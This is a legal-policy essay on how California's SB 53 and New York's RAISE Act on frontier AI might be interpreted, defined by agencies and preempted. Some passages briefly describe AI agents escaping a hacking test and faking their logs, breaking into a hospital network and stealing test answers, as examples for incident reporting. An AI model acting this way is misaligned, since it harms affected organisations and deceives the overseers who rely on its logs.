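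Courts require less clarity from a law that imposes civil penalties on businesses than from a criminal law. One reason the US Supreme Court gave in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is that a business may be able to ask the authorities what a regulation means. That reason applies better in New York, where the DFS office can publish answers, than in California, where SB 53 doesn't require any official to answer a developer's question. So the fair-notice argument may be stronger in California, even though SB 53 calls for broad readings.

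The argument's strength also depends on the facts. A developer whose model kills 200 people in one unsupervised cyberattack can't complain that the law is unclear about smaller attacks. But suppose another company's agents escape from a hacking test next spring, fake their logs and injure nobody, and the company files no report because Snow said the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify. That company could fairly object to a $1 million penalty, though the Attorney General could reply that Snow spoke for a different office and about a different attack.

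Fair notice is a much weaker defense when a developer is accused of breaking its own framework, because the developer chose the words. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, but a judge might reason similarly about a company that calls its own promise ambiguous, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

A judge could adopt a broad reading and still be fair to the first defendant, because both laws set a maximum penalty but no minimum. The judge could hold that developers must report any harm but order a small penalty because the rule had been unclear, an excuse later defendants would not have.

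New York's act has no clause telling courts to read it broadly. Courts there often give laws that protect the public a broad reading anyway, but in *Wang* the New York Court of Appeals read a statute narrowly because it departed from the common law, the rules judges have built up through past decisions. A developer could argue that the duties to publish a framework and report incidents are also new, so courts should read them narrowly.

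### Why there may be few judgments

A court's reading matters only if a case reaches a ruling, and few cases may get that far. Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's civil penalties, and the RAISE Act creates no right for private parties to sue. There are also few large frontier developers, so even an active Attorney General would have few possible defendants.

The penalties are small enough to encourage settlement. A company facing a maximum penalty of $1 million and a trial that would cost $4 million in legal fees would save money by paying the full penalty, even if it were sure it would win. The Attorney General also has a reason to settle, since losing would give every other developer a narrow reading to cite. In New York, the Attorney General can accept a written promise to stop a practice instead of filing a lawsuit, so a dispute might end without going before a judge.

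A company might fight anyway if a broad reading would affect every model it releases. Losing a $1 million case matters much more if it means delaying each later release by a month.

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts in either state, so a term gets a settled meaning only if someone appeals, which can take years. For example, California's utilities commission adopted its solar policy in 2022, and the appeals court issued its second decision on it in 2026.

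Judges might interpret the laws in other kinds of cases. A California whistleblower can sue an employer. A developer in either state could ask a court to declare what the law requires, if it could show a real dispute, but it would have to describe its own conduct in public, which it might not want to do. Someone who lost money because a developer broke SB 53 might also try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law that they couldn't sue under directly. The developer would argue that the Legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53.

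The first appellate ruling in either state would probably influence courts in both. A California decision on "catastrophic risk" wouldn't bind a New York judge, but the two definitions are almost identical, and New York lawyers would have little else to cite.

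## Should an agency have the power to define these terms, and who could grant it?

An agency could usefully define terms such as "more than 50 people", because almost any clear answer would help developers and new technology won't make the answer obsolete. The case is weaker for technical tests of how dangerous a model is. In California, only the Legislature or the voters could grant a general power to define SB 53's terms, and the main proposals to strengthen the law would add duties rather than grant that power. New York's definitions may guide companies in both states, unless Congress overrides both laws.

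### The case for official definitions

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which disliked SB 53's subjective terms, also asked for a "right to cure" of at least 60 days, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The Attorney General would have to warn a company before seeking a penalty, and the company could avoid the penalty by fixing the problem in time. That would work well for a framework that left out a required topic but badly for incident reports, because a company could stay silent about a borderline incident and file only if the Attorney General found out. A definition published in advance would also give companies fair warning, without weakening the 15-day reporting deadline.

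When Governor Hochul proposed the DFS office, the industry group Tech:NYC (2026) said the office would provide the "clear, consistent framework" that businesses need. The office had not yet defined any terms, and the group might be less supportive of a clear definition if it were also strict.

Official definitions would also help outsiders compare companies. The Assembly's analysis says the safety documents published with new models vary so much in detail that some models can falsely seem safer than others. Definitions that each company sets for itself can have the same effect. Suppose two companies each estimate a 1 in 20,000 annual chance that their model will contribute to a catastrophe. One treats any chance above 1 in 100,000 as material and reports a catastrophic risk. The other uses a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and reports none, so its model looks safer even though the estimated risk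 is the same. With one official threshold, readers could compare the two reports, though they would still have to trust each company's estimate.

The last argument is that a shared definition would remove a competitive disadvantage for cautious companies. SB 53 already applies to every frontier developer, but companies can read its text differently. If one company reports every incident that hurts somebody and its rival reports only those with more than 50 victims, the cautious company spends more time answering officials' questions. Supporters of SB 53 also argued from competition, but they were defending the statute, not an agency with power to interpret it. Anthropic supported the bill partly because, without it, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", and Senator Scott Wiener's office said it would create a level playing field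 by turning voluntary commitments into law.

### The case against them

A definition can go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments risk "entrenching ineffective policies" if they respond to AI too early, but also that waiting could leave society exposed. Suppose an agency had decided in 2024 that a person meaningfully supervises a model by approving each of its actions. That might have been sensible when a model took ten actions an hour, but an operator who now approves 4,000 actions overnight without reading them would still meet the definition.

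However, an agency can usually correct a regulation faster than a legislature can correct a statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, argued that policymakers should be able to update numerical thresholds and even "change the metrics altogether". It cited the European Union's AI Act, which has a default threshold of 10^25 computing operations but lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as how many businesses use a model. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator to risky models that the thresholds miss. The report was discussing which models a law should cover, but definitions of risk can also become outdated. An agency could make its definitions expire every two years unless it renewed them.

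Anthropic preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. A company that writes its own framework can add a safeguard in the same week it discovers a new danger, while an agency might need months. This is a good reason not to let an agency dictate every test and safeguard, although companies can also use their flexibility to weaken their promises. It is a much weaker reason not to let an agency define statutory terms, because a company can't change the meaning of "serious injury" in a statute by revising its framework.

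Agencies may not know enough to write good definitions. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and the DFS office is still new. An inexperienced agency might define "materially increased catastrophic risk" by a test that nobody can perform reliably. But officials don't need to understand neural networks to decide whether sales missed during an outage count as lost property. They can also recruit people who do. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

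Others have joined AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the 2025 California report and co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. This doesn't show that their advice was biased, but few people understand both frontier AI and regulation, so officials might hope to work later for the companies whose duties they define.

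Large companies could also push for definitions that hurt smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly new safety duties could create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI. SB 53 limits this risk by placing its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, but smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents.

Keeping the power with legislators wouldn't prevent lobbying. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says that technology companies pressed their views "aggressively" and led Hochul to temper the RAISE Act. An agency at least has to publish its draft regulation, take comments and answer them, so the public can see who asked for which changes.

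A legislature could meet the stronger objections by limiting the agency's power. It could let the agency decide how to count victims, losses and days, but require it to get advice from independent scientists before defining any term that depends on a model's abilities.

### Did New York make its act specific enough?

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she announced an agreement to add frameworks with "standardized criteria". She also promised to clarify that if an unaffiliated company had modified a model, the original developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes this quite detailed clarification.

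The amended act is more specific in some ways. It lists the topics a framework must cover and the kinds of incident developers must report. It also drops the ban on releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a phrase companies could have argued about before every release. DWT's 2026 advisory concludes that the amendments address Hochul's concerns by aligning the act with SB 53.

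But New York also copied ambiguous terms from California's law, such as "materially contribute" and "single incident". eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes the frameworks as setting out general approaches rather than specific requirements. That suits companies that want flexibility, but general approaches are poorly suited to clarifying vague terms.

The original text was clearer about "distilled" models, small ones that developers train to imitate larger ones, because it expressly covered them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final definition leaves them out, so the act doesn't cover them. That seems right for a distilled model whose own training used little computing power. If the DFS office tried to include such models by counting the operations used to train the larger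 model, developers could object that the legislature had deliberately removed distilled models.

The amendments therefore fixed part of the problem and left much of the rest to the DFS office. City & State (2025), a New York politics publication, reports that Hochul opened negotiations with text almost identical to SB 53. SB 53 grants no general power to make regulations, so negotiators probably added that power to New York's act during the talks.

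The legislature could also make the office's power harder to challenge by changing "implement" in section 1429 to "implement, interpret and define the terms of". Developers could then no longer argue that implementing a law doesn't include defining its words.

### What would the proposals for California add?

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

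These would be new duties, and the request as reported doesn't give any agency the power to interpret them. Its wording would also create disputes. An agent that broke into a hospital's network and shut down its computers without reading any files might not be covered, because the wording requires a threat to confidential information as well as to security. If an agent stole answers to a test, somebody would have to decide whether those answers were confidential.

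After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. Nathan Calvin of Encode emphasized the audits the bill could have led to and the duty to prevent a loss of control. Reviving all of SB 1047 would also bring back its board and official guidance, but reviving only the audits and safeguards would leave SB 53's definitions as unclear as they are now.

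OpenAI has also backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Auditors must interpret a company's framework to judge whether the company followed it, so their reports could gradually lead to shared interpretations. Those interpretations wouldn't bind the Attorney General or a court unless a statute made them binding. The Governor's November recommendation to expand incident reporting would add a duty without giving anyone the power to interpret the terms.

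No bill to amend SB 53 is pending in early December 2026. The Legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, and a new one begins on December 7. Lawmakers could then create an official interpreter with one sentence:

> The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations to implement, interpret and make specific the provisions of this chapter.

This would largely solve the problem of underground regulations. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, and the office would still need time to write the regulations. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

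The Legislature could instead give the power to the Attorney General, as it did under the CCPA. California would then avoid New York's problem of one office writing definitions while another decides whether to enforce them. But a prosecutor might write broad definitions to make later cases easier to win. The Office of Emergency Services has less reason to do that, and it sees the incident reports, so it should learn where the current terms cause trouble.

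### Could New York's definitions work in both states?

New York's definitions might become California's in practice without either legislature acting, because the two statutes use such similar wording. Suppose the DFS office adopts a regulation requiring developers to report any harm from a materialized catastrophic risk, and a model then injures 12 people. The developer must explain to New York why the incident qualifies. It could hardly tell California a week later that the same incident doesn't qualify under nearly identical wording. Its lawyers would probably advise it to file in both states.

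Developers couldn't rely as safely on a lenient New York definition in California. If the DFS office required reports only when an incident had more than 50 victims, California's Attorney General could still sue over the 12 injuries. The developer could argue that New York's reading was persuasive and that it had no fair notice of a stricter one, but a California judge would owe the DFS office no deference, because the office doesn't administer SB 53. Companies operating in both states would therefore tend to follow the stricter reading.

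When one state copies another's statute, courts often assume that it also adopted the meaning that the first state's courts had given the words. That assumption gives California courts no reason to follow New York's regulations, because New York copied California's statute. A New York regulation on the 72-hour deadline, or on describing "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, also couldn't define terms in SB 53, because SB 53 doesn't contain that language.

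California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't formally adopt New York's definitions, since SB 53 lets it designate only federal standards. The Legislature could copy a particular definition into SB 53. Adopting in advance any definition the DFS office might write would be riskier, because a court could hold that the Legislature had given away its power to another state's agency.

Officials could also coordinate informally. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. If California officials could see which incidents New York counted and why, they could more easily treat similar incidents alike. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment of the two laws because it would create "clearer expectations" for companies operating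 across state lines. Different interpretations could undo that benefit even if the statutes never changed.

### What could Congress do?

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026, according to Mission Local. Representative Ro Khanna told the outlet that regulation belongs at the federal level and called for an AI Safety Institute to oversee reinforcement learning. Cheng's *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bonta, California's attorney general, sees a role for both state enforcement and federal legislation.

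The federal bills differ in whether they would create an interpreter. The Frontier Act from Representative Trahan's office would give an Under Secretary of Commerce power over thresholds and the minimum contents of frameworks. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the summer of 2026 would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" covered systems, according to Spangler. This new duty would not settle what "catastrophic risk" means in the state laws.

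In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reports, and only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws, which is called **preemption**. A December 2025 executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. DWT considers both SB 53 and the RAISE Act possible "prime targets", and notes that the administration's later National Policy Framework calls for preempting state laws on "AI development". In September 2026, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine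 American innovation". Hochul called President Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

The order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Berman and Oberfield say it is an open question whether such suits are viable. One likely argument is that a state has interfered too much with commerce between states. MultiState suggests that the RAISE Act's geographical limit could help protect it. SB 53 has no such limit, but many of the largest developers are based in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from other states, so an effect on business elsewhere isn't enough by itself to invalidate a state law.

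Congress could preempt the laws more reliably, but the effect would depend on the wording. A ban on all state regulation of catastrophic AI risk would make both acts' main duties unenforceable, along with the DFS office's regulations. A ban limited to state laws on "AI development" might still let states require transparency reports when developers release models, but not summaries of risk from internal use. Judges would have to decide how much of the framework requirements survived, because frameworks cover both development and release. If Congress instead set minimum standards and let states go further, both acts could survive with their ambiguities.

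Preemption without a federal replacement would remove the state interpreters and put nobody in their place. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but it made a related point when it supported SB 53, writing that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

If Congress wrote a replacement, it would also have to decide who interprets it. In *Loper Bright*, the US Supreme Court recognized that Congress can expressly let an agency define a particular term. A bill could, for example, let the Secretary of Commerce define "materially contribute" by regulation. Courts would still check whether the definition was reasonable and within the power granted, but it would be clear that Congress meant the agency to write one.
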